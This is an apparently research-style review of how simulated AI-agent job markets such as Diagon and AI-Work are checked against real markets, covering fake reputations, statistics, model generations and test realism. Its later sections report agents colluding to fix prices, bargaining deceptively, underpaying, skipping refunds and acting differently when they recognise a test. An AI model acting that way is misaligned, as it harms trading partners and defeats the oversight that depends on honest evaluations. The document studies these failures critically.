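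Many reviewers seem to be connected. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet first got its money and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Removing those reviewers' ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents on Base with none. Some of the flagged reviewers may be independent, because a company that manages wallets for many customers can legitimately fund them all from one account, as Ling and colleagues point out. The lack of any proof of purchase is a stronger reason to distrust the ratings.

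By comparison, reputation looks unusually trustworthy in the testbeds. Every rating in AI-Work reflects measured skill, and every payment record in Diagon comes from a completed contract. An experiment on public records in either system therefore shows the effect of honest records, and public records could have a much weaker effect if most were fake.

Public blockchains may miss a lot of activity. A contributor to *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, suggests that sparse public records could be traces of more extensive private activity. Agents that hire each other inside one company's software, or pay by ordinary invoice, would not appear in any of these datasets. The low figures therefore cover only open, blockchain-based markets.

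Ramji and colleagues propose replacing ratings with payment histories. Suppose the retailer's agent has paid a data service $10, and another customer has paid the same service $4 and a report writer $6. In the simplest version of the system, the retailer's agent gives the report writer a score of $4, the smallest of the three payments that connect them. A fraudulent report writer can invent customers that pay it any amount, but to connect them to the retailer's agent, it must also pay the data service real money that it can't get back.

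In tests on the histories of 813 buyers, one version of this system correctly predicted the next new provider for 23.6% of them, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. A simulated attacker had to spend the equivalent of 20% of the buyers' total spending to manipulate the ratings. But a payment is only indirect evidence of quality, since a customer may pay for a report and then find it useless. The method also needs customers who share suppliers. On a board where each agent has done only a few jobs, many good contractors would have no connection to a new poster and therefore no score.

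## How simulated markets are checked against real ones

Live job boards are still too small and too poorly recorded to show whether testbeds describe agent markets correctly. Researchers therefore rely mostly on less direct checks. The table lists five kinds, from weakest to strongest, and how far the two main testbeds have met each one:

| Check | Diagon | AI-Work |
|---|---|---|
| Results hold in repeated runs and under changed settings | For some averages, but not for rankings of model families | For prices, but not for training |
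| The market reproduces broad facts about real economies | Not tested | Yes, with agents that act at random |
| Results agree with studies of human markets | Not tested | In part |
| Agents do realistic work | In part | Not in the main experiments |
| The testbed predicts a real market's outcome in advance | Not tested | Not tested |

An experiment that does well on a strong check can still do badly on a weak one. Project Deal, for example, had real people trading real goods, but Anthropic ran each version of the market only twice.

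### Repeated runs and changed settings

Diagon's three original baseline runs ended with average balances of $153.60, $177.00 and $167.40. In the April version, Liu and colleagues considered this spread small enough to justify testing each rule change with a single run. But three runs give only a rough estimate of how much the average can vary. The standard 95% prediction range for a fourth run under the same rules is about $108 to $224. The effect of a rule that cut average wealth by a third could therefore have been mistaken for chance variation, so the extra runs in later versions were needed.

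Diagon also saves time by storing the result of each finished task. It can reuse that result when another contractor picks the same worker model for the same task, provided that both contractors have the matching skill or both lack it. The agents still make every bidding, hiring and payment decision each time.

Liu and colleagues argue in the April version that replay does not distort the market, citing their finding that the quality of the work explains 55% of the variation in payments. That figure shows that posters respond to quality fairly consistently, but it is not a comparison between a replayed market and one in which workers do every task from scratch. The July version adds a replay test in which the underpayment rate for adequate work had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, so that rate is at least repeatable.

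The replay store held about 1,600 results, slightly more than one for each of the 1,404 combinations of 234 tasks, three worker models and two skill conditions. A contractor that repeats a job will therefore usually get the same result at the same cost, whereas Bai and colleagues found that real costs vary widely from run to run. When the system looks up a stored result, it also ignores how much reasoning the contractor told its worker to do. A contractor that skimps on reasoning could get the result of a more careful run, so a replayed market can't reliably show this kind of shirking.

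AI-Work's main check was to repeat its experiments under different rules. When Chiu and colleagues showed agents past winning prices, late winning bids fell in all ten versions of the market, by 5 to 24 percentage points of the budget. The direction of the effect therefore does not depend on one particular scoring formula or way of calculating reputation.

Their explanation of the effect's size is less well supported. They report that the effect is strongest when a low price can easily make up for a poor reputation. But winning bids fell by 6 points in a market where this was easy and by 7 points in one where it was not. The average of all bids, including losing ones, fell by 20 points in the first market and 13 in the second, which fits their explanation better.

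All ten versions also used the same language model, made work free for contractors and measured quality almost perfectly. Their agreement therefore doesn't show what would happen in a market where work isn't free or clients misjudge its quality. Another useful test is to change the model, as Anthropic did when it re-ran Project Swap's trading floors.

### Broad facts about real economies

Chiu and colleagues checked AI-Work against two stylised facts, which are broad regularities of real economies that a simulation should reproduce. Under the version of Okun's law they use, output falls by about 2% for each extra percentage point of unemployment. The second stylised fact is the Beveridge curve, which shows that unemployment is usually lower when more jobs are vacant.

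Both patterns appeared in AI-Work. R², the share of the variation that the fitted line or curve explains, was 0.436 for the Okun relation and 0.843 for the Beveridge curve. Chiu and colleagues divided each run into periods of ten rounds and plotted one point per period. They varied the number of agents from 30 to 100, as well as the number of task types, the chance that each job appeared and the mix of budgets. The paper gives the number of runs as 20 in the main text but 50 in the appendix.

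The agents in these runs acted at random, and a simple example shows why they could still produce a Beveridge curve. Suppose 100 agents each apply for one job, chosen at random, and each job takes one applicant:

| Jobs on offer | Jobs filled | Agents without work | Jobs left vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43 | 57% | 13% |
| 100 | 63 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 79 | 21% | 61% |

Unemployment falls as vacancies rise even when agents choose jobs at random. Some agents pick the same job by chance, which leaves other jobs with no applicants. Adding jobs then lowers unemployment and raises vacancies, producing a Beveridge curve. Chiu and colleagues varied the number of jobs per agent themselves, so a curve of this kind was almost certain to appear. In a real economy, booms and recessions change that ratio.

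The Okun relation could also come from arithmetic. If output is proportional to the number of agents at work, one extra percentage point of unemployment reduces output by 1/(1 − u) percent, where u is the unemployment rate. That is 1.05% when 5% of agents are idle and 2% when half are. The 2:1 ratio could therefore arise just because the market had about half as much work as its agents could do, although the calculation is complicated by AI-Work's agents being able to do several jobs at once. In real economies, the ratio is above one partly because firms also cut hours and some people stop looking for work. AI-Work has no equivalent of either, so even a ratio that matched real data exactly would have a different cause.

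These checks are still useful for finding faults in the matching procedure. If AI-Work had left many jobs vacant while most agents were idle, the plots would probably have shown it. But the checks provide almost no evidence about language models, because random agents pass both tests. Language models could pass them too without behaving realistically, much as Gode and Sunder's random traders made an auction efficient. Chiu and colleagues describe the plots as directional sanity checks and do not claim that AI-Work is calibrated to any human labour market.

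Reproducing a regularity that depends on people's judgement would be a harder test. On human platforms, ratings bunch near the top of the scale. In the data that Gao and colleagues studied, only 24 of 802 completed projects received a rating below 7 out of 10. The language models in AI-Work had average reputations of 2.7 to 3.4 out of 5, although these averages include types of work that an agent rarely did. AI-Work has no clients who inflate ratings out of politeness. If agents that hire others turn out to be as generous as human clients, reputations in real markets will be much less informative than AI-Work's.

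The simulated town in Nepal did poorly when checked against real data, because its agents spent far less of a cash gift than human households do.

### Agreement with studies of human markets

The fall in prices in AI-Work only partly matches what Hong and colleagues found among human freelancers, although Chiu and colleagues write that it mirrors those findings.

Open bids give freelancers some idea of what a job will cost and show them how strong the competition is. Freelancers who see much stronger rivals may not bid, which could explain why sealed auctions drew 18.4% more bids. But buyers in open auctions were 55.3% more likely to choose a freelancer and, once they had chosen one, 22.1% more likely to reach a contract.

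In their summary of the study, Hong and Pavlou say that the data come from 2009 and 2010 and that buyers paid extra to keep bids sealed. Buyers who paid may have had more unusual or confidential projects, so part of the difference could come from the projects rather than the auction format.

Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by studying a platform-wide switch to sealed bids. They compared 1,926 auctions from the three months before the switch and the three months after. The average bid fell by 16.5%, but winning bids did not change significantly, which the high opening offers in open auctions could explain. Buyers also became 6.1 percentage points more likely to hire someone. The study has no control group, so other changes during those six months could have affected the results, although the platform introduced no other new policies.

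The three studies compare as follows:

| Study | What bidders could see under the open rule | Prices | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | Winning prices from the previous round | Late winning bids 10 points lower when open | Agents bid in about 81% of rounds under both rules |
| Hong and colleagues | Rivals' bids on the same job | Buyers $10.87 better off when open | More bids when sealed |
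| Gao and colleagues | Rivals' bids on the same job | Bids 16.5% lower when sealed, winning bids unchanged | 10.3% fewer bidders when sealed |

In AI-Work, as in Hong and colleagues' study, buyers do better when bidders know more about prices. AI-Work does not reproduce their result on participation, and their explanation cannot apply where work is free.

The human evidence is also mixed, so it could have supported almost any result. If visible prices had raised bids in AI-Work, Chiu and colleagues could have cited Gao and colleagues instead. Researchers could make the test fairer by specifying the human study and the outcomes to match before running the simulation. For instance, they could let agents bid one after another and revise their bids, then hide the bids halfway through the run. To match what happened on the platform, average bids would have to fall by about a sixth while winning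 bids stayed the same, and a testbed would be unlikely to produce both results by luck.

Randomised experiments on human platforms would make even better targets. Chiu and colleagues cite one by John Horton, in which a minimum wage led to fewer firms hiring, fewer hours worked and fewer low-wage jobs posted. Researchers could impose a minimum bid in a testbed and check whether job posters there also hire less.

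A testbed that fails such a test is not necessarily wrong, since agents may really behave differently from people. Agreement is easier to interpret. For example, Shah and colleagues found that the winner's curse also occurs in language models. Even then, the models' training data may have included descriptions of the human experiments.

### How realistic the work is

The best evidence on whether agents can do real freelance work comes from outside the testbeds. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on projects that professionals had already completed for pay. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the test contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, in fields including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase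 in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

Automation rates have risen quickly:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
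| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the highest figure to July 2026. That is about 39 of the 240 projects, up from six at launch. Stronger models have come out since, so the current rate is probably higher.

The rate counts every project equally, although some are worth far more than others. Scale AI reports that the median project is worth $200 and takes a professional about 11.5 hours. The average is $600, so a few large projects account for much of the total value. If agents succeed mainly on the smaller ones, they can do much less than 16% of the work by value.

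Diagon's tasks are much easier than the freelance projects. In Diagon's market, where Opus 4.6 was the strongest worker model available to contractors, 59.3% of the work passed. The same model successfully completed 4.2% of the freelance projects. These rates reflect different standards, since a Diagon task may need only one correct answer, while a freelance project needs a finished product that a client would accept. Still, the gap is large enough to change how a market would work. If posters paid for freelance projects as they did in Diagon, where complete failures earned 59% of the bid, contractors with a 4.2% success rate would still collect about 61% of what they bid.

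If contractors were paid only for accepted work, one with a 16.1% success rate could spend at most $32 in tokens on each attempt at a $200 project before it lost money on average. At the 2.5% rate of October 2025, the limit would have been $5. Whether an agent market for such projects can exist may therefore depend more on the success rate than on the market rules that testbeds usually vary.

The Remote Labor Index has limits as a guide to agent markets. Many of its projects involve design, video or sound, so its results could understate how well agents do on code and documents. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a high score would not mean that agents could do a whole digital job from start to finish.

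It also has no market, so agents do not bid, choose projects or compete on price. Its evaluators can compare the work with a professional's version, which a real client would not have. Researchers could fill part of this gap by giving the agents' finished projects to Diagon's posters and asking them how much to pay. Comparing those payments with the human verdicts would show how often the posters misjudged realistic work.

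AI-Work is further from real work than Diagon. In a version used outside its main experiments, agents carry out small tasks, but Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that even these tasks leave out agreeing on requirements, negotiating a contract and settling disputes over delivery.

### Predicting a market before seeing it

The strongest check on a testbed is to publish its forecast of what a real market will do and see whether the forecast is right. None of the agent-market studies discussed so far has done this. Liu and colleagues name field evaluation as a next step for Diagon. Chiu and colleagues write that AI-Work is "not a predictive model of real labor markets" and that its results are not quantitative forecasts.

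The AI-Work paper calls its work somewhat prescient because it was drafted before the agent job boards of early 2026 appeared. The boards share features with AI-Work, such as job listings, bids and public reputations, but human freelance platforms already had all of these, so the resemblance was not hard to foresee. A real predictive success would concern a result the simulation produces, such as the level of prices or the share of work that goes to the top agents. Project Swap's re-runs don't count as predictions because they came after the real trades.

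A suitable test would be simple. Suppose a job board plans to show contractors past winning prices. Researchers first run a testbed with the models and tasks common on the board and publish a forecast of the effect. The board then shows past prices in a random half of its job categories and compares those categories with the rest.

The forecast should also have to beat a simple alternative, such as predicting no change. Suppose winning bids average 70% of the budget, the testbed predicts a fall to 60%, and they fall to 66%. The testbed was right about the direction but missed by six percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by four. A platform that needed to know the size of the effect would have done better without the testbed. Researchers should also include a forecast from random agents, because if it is as accurate, the language models add nothing to the prediction.

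The main obstacle to checking a simulated market against a real one is finding a market with enough real work. If a job board has only a few open jobs, researchers can't divide them into groups large enough to compare, and fictitious payments would distort the prices. A company that already runs many agents internally might be a better partner because it could verify each job and payment.

### The debate over validating simulations

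Researchers argued about how to validate agent-based models long before they used language models in them. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) reviews the main approaches. One is indirect calibration, in which researchers choose some stylised facts, discard every setting that fails to reproduce them, and experiment only with the rest. But very different models can reproduce the same facts, so a match does not show that a model has the right mechanism.

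Chiu and colleagues did not use their stylised facts to narrow down AI-Work's settings in this way. They produced the published plots with a reputation forgetting factor of 0.85, so old results lose weight more slowly than in most of the main experiments, which use 0.5.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that language models may make agent-based models harder to validate. Many of the studies they reviewed relied on whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable, which is a weak test because language models are good at producing plausible text. A language model's decisions are also hard to trace, which is a serious drawback in a method whose main purpose is to explain how individual decisions add up to a larger pattern.

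Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They identify five problems with using language models to simulate people: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers produced by non-human processes, and poor generalisation to new situations. They consider all five solvable and think simulations are already useful for pilot studies and exploration.

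Both papers are mainly about simulating people, so some of their concerns apply differently to agent markets. A poster that approves bad work because it tends to please others is a poor model of a human client, but it may accurately represent the agent a company will use. Low diversity may also be realistic if most real agents run on a few models.

The warning about believability applies fully to agent markets. Chiu and colleagues used a language model to rate their agents' reasoning and had two people check it on 80 samples. The model's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the human ones. This is good evidence that the ratings measure something people also recognise in the text, but it can't show that the agents bid as they did for the reasons they gave. Chiu and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt and measured the change in earnings, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend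 on the agents' explanations.

Poor generalisation is also a problem for agent markets, even when the testbed and the real market use the same model, because a model may bid differently when its instructions, tools or stakes change. Researchers could measure this by giving the same agents the same jobs in a testbed and on a live platform, then comparing their bids.

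## Why a simulated failure or success may not carry over

Testbeds have no record of correct forecasts, so anyone applying a testbed's result to a real market has to check whether the cause of that result exists there too. The result may instead come from the testbed's settings, luck, outdated models or agents that recognised they were being tested.

### Results that come from the settings

Diagon's rules produce some of its results almost automatically. Agents have to trade because they cannot do their own tasks, and the fivefold markup makes most sales profitable. The price only divides this profit between poster and contractor, so their combined wealth is poor evidence of how well they bargain, and agents that bid at random might also have grown rich.

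Because Diagon bans self-execution, its agents never choose between buying work and doing it themselves, so the results also cannot show when they would find trade worthwhile. A similar gap in data misled an agent that ran a real café in Stockholm, which Petersson (2026) describes in *Vending-Bench*, a talk about Andon Labs' experiments. The agent concluded that its opening hours were ideal because the café made no sales when it was closed.

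An accidental difference between two conditions is harder to spot than a published markup. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, audited their own simulation of hotel bookings, where one agent sells a room with extras such as breakfast and another agent buys it. They tested two platform rules together. One stopped sellers from asking about the buyer's budget, and the other stopped them from forcing extras into the basic price. At first, the rules seemed to raise the total gain from trade. But sellers without the rules had to offer a single package, while buyers in the other condition could pick extras one by one. Giving both conditions the same offer format and choice procedure changed the results:

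| Size of the model | Effect of the rules at first | Effect with the same format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion parameters | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion parameters | +28.8 | +23.8 |

In the corrected version, only the loss for the middle model was statistically significant.

Zhu and Chang then replaced the language model with two simple programs. With a seller that maximised its profit, the rules lowered the total gain by 24.5. With one that forced buyers to take extras that cost more than they were worth, the rules raised it by 18.7. The value of the rules therefore depends on how sellers behave, and instructions are an unreliable way to control that. A language model told more strongly to pursue profit earned 33.8 per conversation, compared with 57.5 under the standard instructions, although each figure comes from only six conversations.

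Even a fair comparison of models may hold only under the trading rules used in the test. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) gave four buyers and four sellers the same private values and costs under five sets of trading rules. Agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when they submitted sealed prices and a program matched them, but only 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. The ranking of the models also changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% with sealed prices but 35.2% in a continuous double auction, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81.4%. AI-Work's ranking of eight models might therefore change on a job board where agents negotiate in pairs.

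Settings matter less when researchers compare two conditions that share them. The fivefold markup cannot explain why trade between model families fell when Diagon's agents could see each other's family, because it was the same in both conditions. The effect could still be larger or smaller on a platform with different rules.

### Counting agents as separate cases

Researchers can easily overstate their certainty by treating every agent in a market as an independent case. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that records a million data packets in one run, which gives the researchers a million observations of a single experiment.

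Suppose researchers run two markets of 25 agents each, one with past prices hidden and one with them shown. Agents earn $30 less on average when prices are shown, and earnings within each market have a standard deviation of $40. If the agents were independent, each average would have a standard error (its typical error due to chance) of 40/√25 = $8, and the difference between the averages would have a standard error of √(8² + 8²) ≈ $11.30. The $30 gap would be 2.7 times that standard error, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

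But chance events, such as an early run of valuable tasks, could make all the agents in a market richer. If such events typically move a market's average by $20, the standard error of each average is √(8² + 20²) = $21.50, and the standard error of the difference is about $30.50. Chance alone would then produce a gap of at least $30 about a third of the time. Using 1,000 agents in each market would reduce the standard error of the difference only to $28.30, whereas running ten markets of 25 agents under each rule would reduce it to $9.60.

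Diagon's April version reports that work was better in the market than under self-execution, with a small effect size of 0.19 and a p-value below 0.001. An effect that small needs about 600 independent cases on each side to reach such a p-value, so Liu and colleagues probably counted each task as an independent case. But the market results came from only three runs, and many tasks reused stored results, so the p-value may overstate the strength of the evidence.

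Trade also pushes agents' results in opposite directions, because one agent's gain from a hard bargain is another's loss. This steadies the market's average but widens the gaps between agents, which may help explain why Diagon's rankings of model families changed between versions while average wealth varied by only about 6% between runs.

Each simulated market should count as one observation, mainly because its agents share a history. Interaction can also change the agents themselves. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, made copies of one model that differed only in a private briefing about how to divide a budget. Some copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire shifted by about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had not talked. Copies that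 spent the same number of rounds writing alone showed about three-quarters of this extra shift, so much of it may come from accumulating text rather than from conversation.

Individual runs can also mislead when researchers focus on the most striking ones. Zhu and Chang selected the four hotel buyers for whom the platform rules had raised the total gain most, by an average of 229. When they repeated these buyers' conversations three times, the average increase fell to 37.6 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. More runs largely solve these problems, and they are much easier to arrange in a simulation than on a live platform.

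### Results from older models

Diagon's traders run on small, cheap models, and Chiu and colleagues compared models from 2025 in AI-Work. Tests repeated across model generations suggest that some results could reverse with newer models.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash.

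Cooperation varied with model size as well as age. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time, compared with 40% for its small Haiku models, and GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Diagon's posters face a similar temptation to underpay, so its results for GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 may not apply to larger models from the same developers. Competitive behaviour differed much less between models, which suggests that findings about undercutting may stay valid for longer than findings about fairness.

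Andon Labs' vending-machine simulations show no steady trend either. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the deceptive bargaining seen in earlier Claude models had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8 but returned in Claude Fable 5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap this large would occur about one time in ten.

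Newer models do not always earn more. Petersson reports that Opus 4.7 made more money than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. He attributes Opus 4.8's decline to Anthropic removing some training in business skills. Such a change could alter a market even if its rules stayed the same. Researchers can guard against this by testing each rule with models from several developers, since an effect that appears in all of them is more likely to persist after the next upgrade.

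### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it concludes that nobody can be hurt. In Andon Labs' simulation, Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Nadeau writes in *AI pulls back the curtain* that models frequently notice when a suspicious scenario is a simulation.

If an agent recognises that it is being tested, its results could look either too good or too bad. It might behave well because it expects researchers to read its reasoning, or cheat because the victims are imaginary. Researchers cannot tell from its remarks which effect is larger. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later in the same run considered proposing it. Agents can also misbehave without the excuse that the market is simulated. Petersson shows Claude Opus 4.6 deciding whether to skip a $3.50 refund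 because "every dollar counts", with no mention of a simulation.

Diagon and AI-Work both contain clues that a capable model could use to recognise a test, such as numbered rounds and a leaderboard, and Diagon's tasks come from public benchmarks. Searching the agents' reasoning for remarks about being tested would not rule this out, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has therefore tried comparing records of its tests with records of real use to measure how realistic the tests look.

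Andon Labs has tried to make simulations more realistic by copying a real business, including the agent's accumulated history, and simulating what happens next. Petersson reports that agents then show much less sign of recognising a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The method also lets researchers repeat a real incident. After a radio station run by Gemini played a Nazi-era marching song at a listener's request, Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Researchers could similarly copy an AI contractor's history from a job board and test how the contractor responds to an unfair payment.

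### People, courts and fraud

Human customers find weaknesses that simulated ones may not. Anthropic employees goaded a Claude shopkeeper into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At the Stockholm café, a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, and the Gemini agent explained how to get a barista to apply it. The Claude shopkeeper also turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. None of this could happen in AI-Work, where a fixed formula chooses the contractor.

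Testbeds also leave out courts and regulators, so they may overstate how much companies that fear a fine would collude. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites an experiment in which strict enforcement was necessary to curb collusion. Missing courts matter less for small disputes, because nobody would sue over a $3 underpayment. The paper also notes that many economic simulations involve only two agents.

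Real markets attract people who look for rules to exploit, whereas new agents in Diagon are copies of the richest agent. Diagon also guarantees every contractor at least half its price. Suppose a contractor wins a job at $6 and has a 60% chance of doing it properly. If the poster pays in full for good work and half for bad work, the contractor receives $4.80 on average for attempting the job and $3 for submitting a blank file. Attempting the job is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than $1.80, unless a bad record would reduce the contractor's future work. A fraudster who can keep opening new accounts has little reason to care about that record, so the half-payment rule may look safer in Diagon than it would on an open job board.

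Honest owners would adapt to the rules too. The economist Robert Lucas warned that governments cannot safely predict the effect of a new policy from past behaviour, because people change what they do in response. *ADAGE* (2025) explains why this "Lucas critique" applies to agent-based models with fixed behaviour, and proposes agents that learn as conditions change. Language models partly avoid this problem because they read the rules and revise their notes, but their owners can also rewrite the prompt, buy better tools or retrain the model between jobs.

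Owners have good reason to improve their agents' prompts, since a better prompt won agents about 1.5 times the market share in AI-Work. Once many owners have made the same improvement, prices and quality could differ from those measured in the testbed. A fairer test of a market rule would let several teams tune their agents to it before the market opens.

### The defence that these are the real agents

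The best argument for trusting agent testbeds is that they test the models that would trade in real markets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) suggests that language models may be too rational to reproduce the errors of human traders, but this isn't a drawback when the real traders are also language models.

This defence also answers part of the objection that simulated money means nothing to a model. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that a number in a prompt is a stake only if it persists and limits what the agent can do later. A model does not personally need the money in a real market either, so the difference is what the money lets it do. Earnings in AI-Work buy nothing. In Diagon, the poorest agents risk removal, but agents can keep spending after their money runs out. On a real job board, an agent with no money might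 have to stop working.

The scale of the payments can also matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing the units of the payoffs, with no real consequence for anyone, shifted cooperation by up to 64 percentage points. Five models responded differently, often in opposite directions. Raising real stakes usually has only a modest effect on people. The same model might therefore trade differently on two boards just because one lists prices in dollars and the other in cents.

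Tools change what a model can do. Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, including some that proposed fixing prices. Diagon's traders communicate through bids and written proposals, so it cannot show whether the same models would form a cartel if they had email.

Results also depend on how much agents remember and whether they know which round is the last. AI-Work's agents see only the last ten rounds, while a real contractor could have months of records about a client. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in the ninth round but never in the tenth, which was the last. A job board has no known last round, so a testbed with an announced one could produce more cheating than a real market would.

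The evidence on how much instructions matter is mixed. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that small changes to a prompt can substantially affect how far agents raise prices above the competitive level. In Project Swap, however, the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did. Using the same model therefore makes a tendency more likely to carry over, but the exact size of an effect probably will not.

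Andon Labs' real shop in San Francisco also shows that a good simulated score does not guarantee a profitable business. Opus 4.7, which led the vending-machine simulation, was one of three Claude models that ran the shop between March and June 2026. The shop took in $17,194 and spent $15,744, or 92% of that revenue, on tokens before paying for stock or rent. A shop is harder to run than a vending machine, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of moving from simulation to reality.

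### Why finding a failure tells us more than not finding one

One clear case is enough to show that a failure is possible. Fable 5's cartels show that a model can fix prices without being told to, but not how often this would happen in real companies. Petersson makes the same point about the single incident at the radio station.

The absence of a failure in a simulation is much weaker evidence than the presence of one. Opus 4.8 refused the marching song 25 times out of 25, but a model that would play it 5% of the time has a 28% chance of refusing every time in 25 trials. Failures of a whole market are even easier to miss, because each run gives only one observation. If a set of rules led to collapse in one market out of ten, there would be a 35% chance that ten simulated markets all survived.

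Some failures are also too rare to show up reliably in a testbed. Suppose a fraud succeeds once in 10,000 trades. There is about an 82% chance that it would never succeed in Diagon's three original baseline runs, which had 1,957 trades in total. A platform with a million trades a year would see about 100 cases. Crises that spread between platforms might never appear in a testbed, because it contains only one market.

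A test that finds no problem is more convincing when researchers know it could have found one. For example, by adding a scripted seller that forced unwanted extras on buyers, Zhu and Chang checked that their measurements would detect the harm that the rules were meant to prevent. Diagon's researchers could similarly add a contractor that always submits blank files and see how long posters keep hiring it.

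A failure in a testbed may be impossible in a real market that lacks its cause. Agent Bazaar's bankruptcies came partly from daily overheads and a tax on cash. An AI contractor whose owner can switch it off does not face these charges. Diagon's underpayments, by contrast, could recur on any job board that lets agents judge work and decide the payment.
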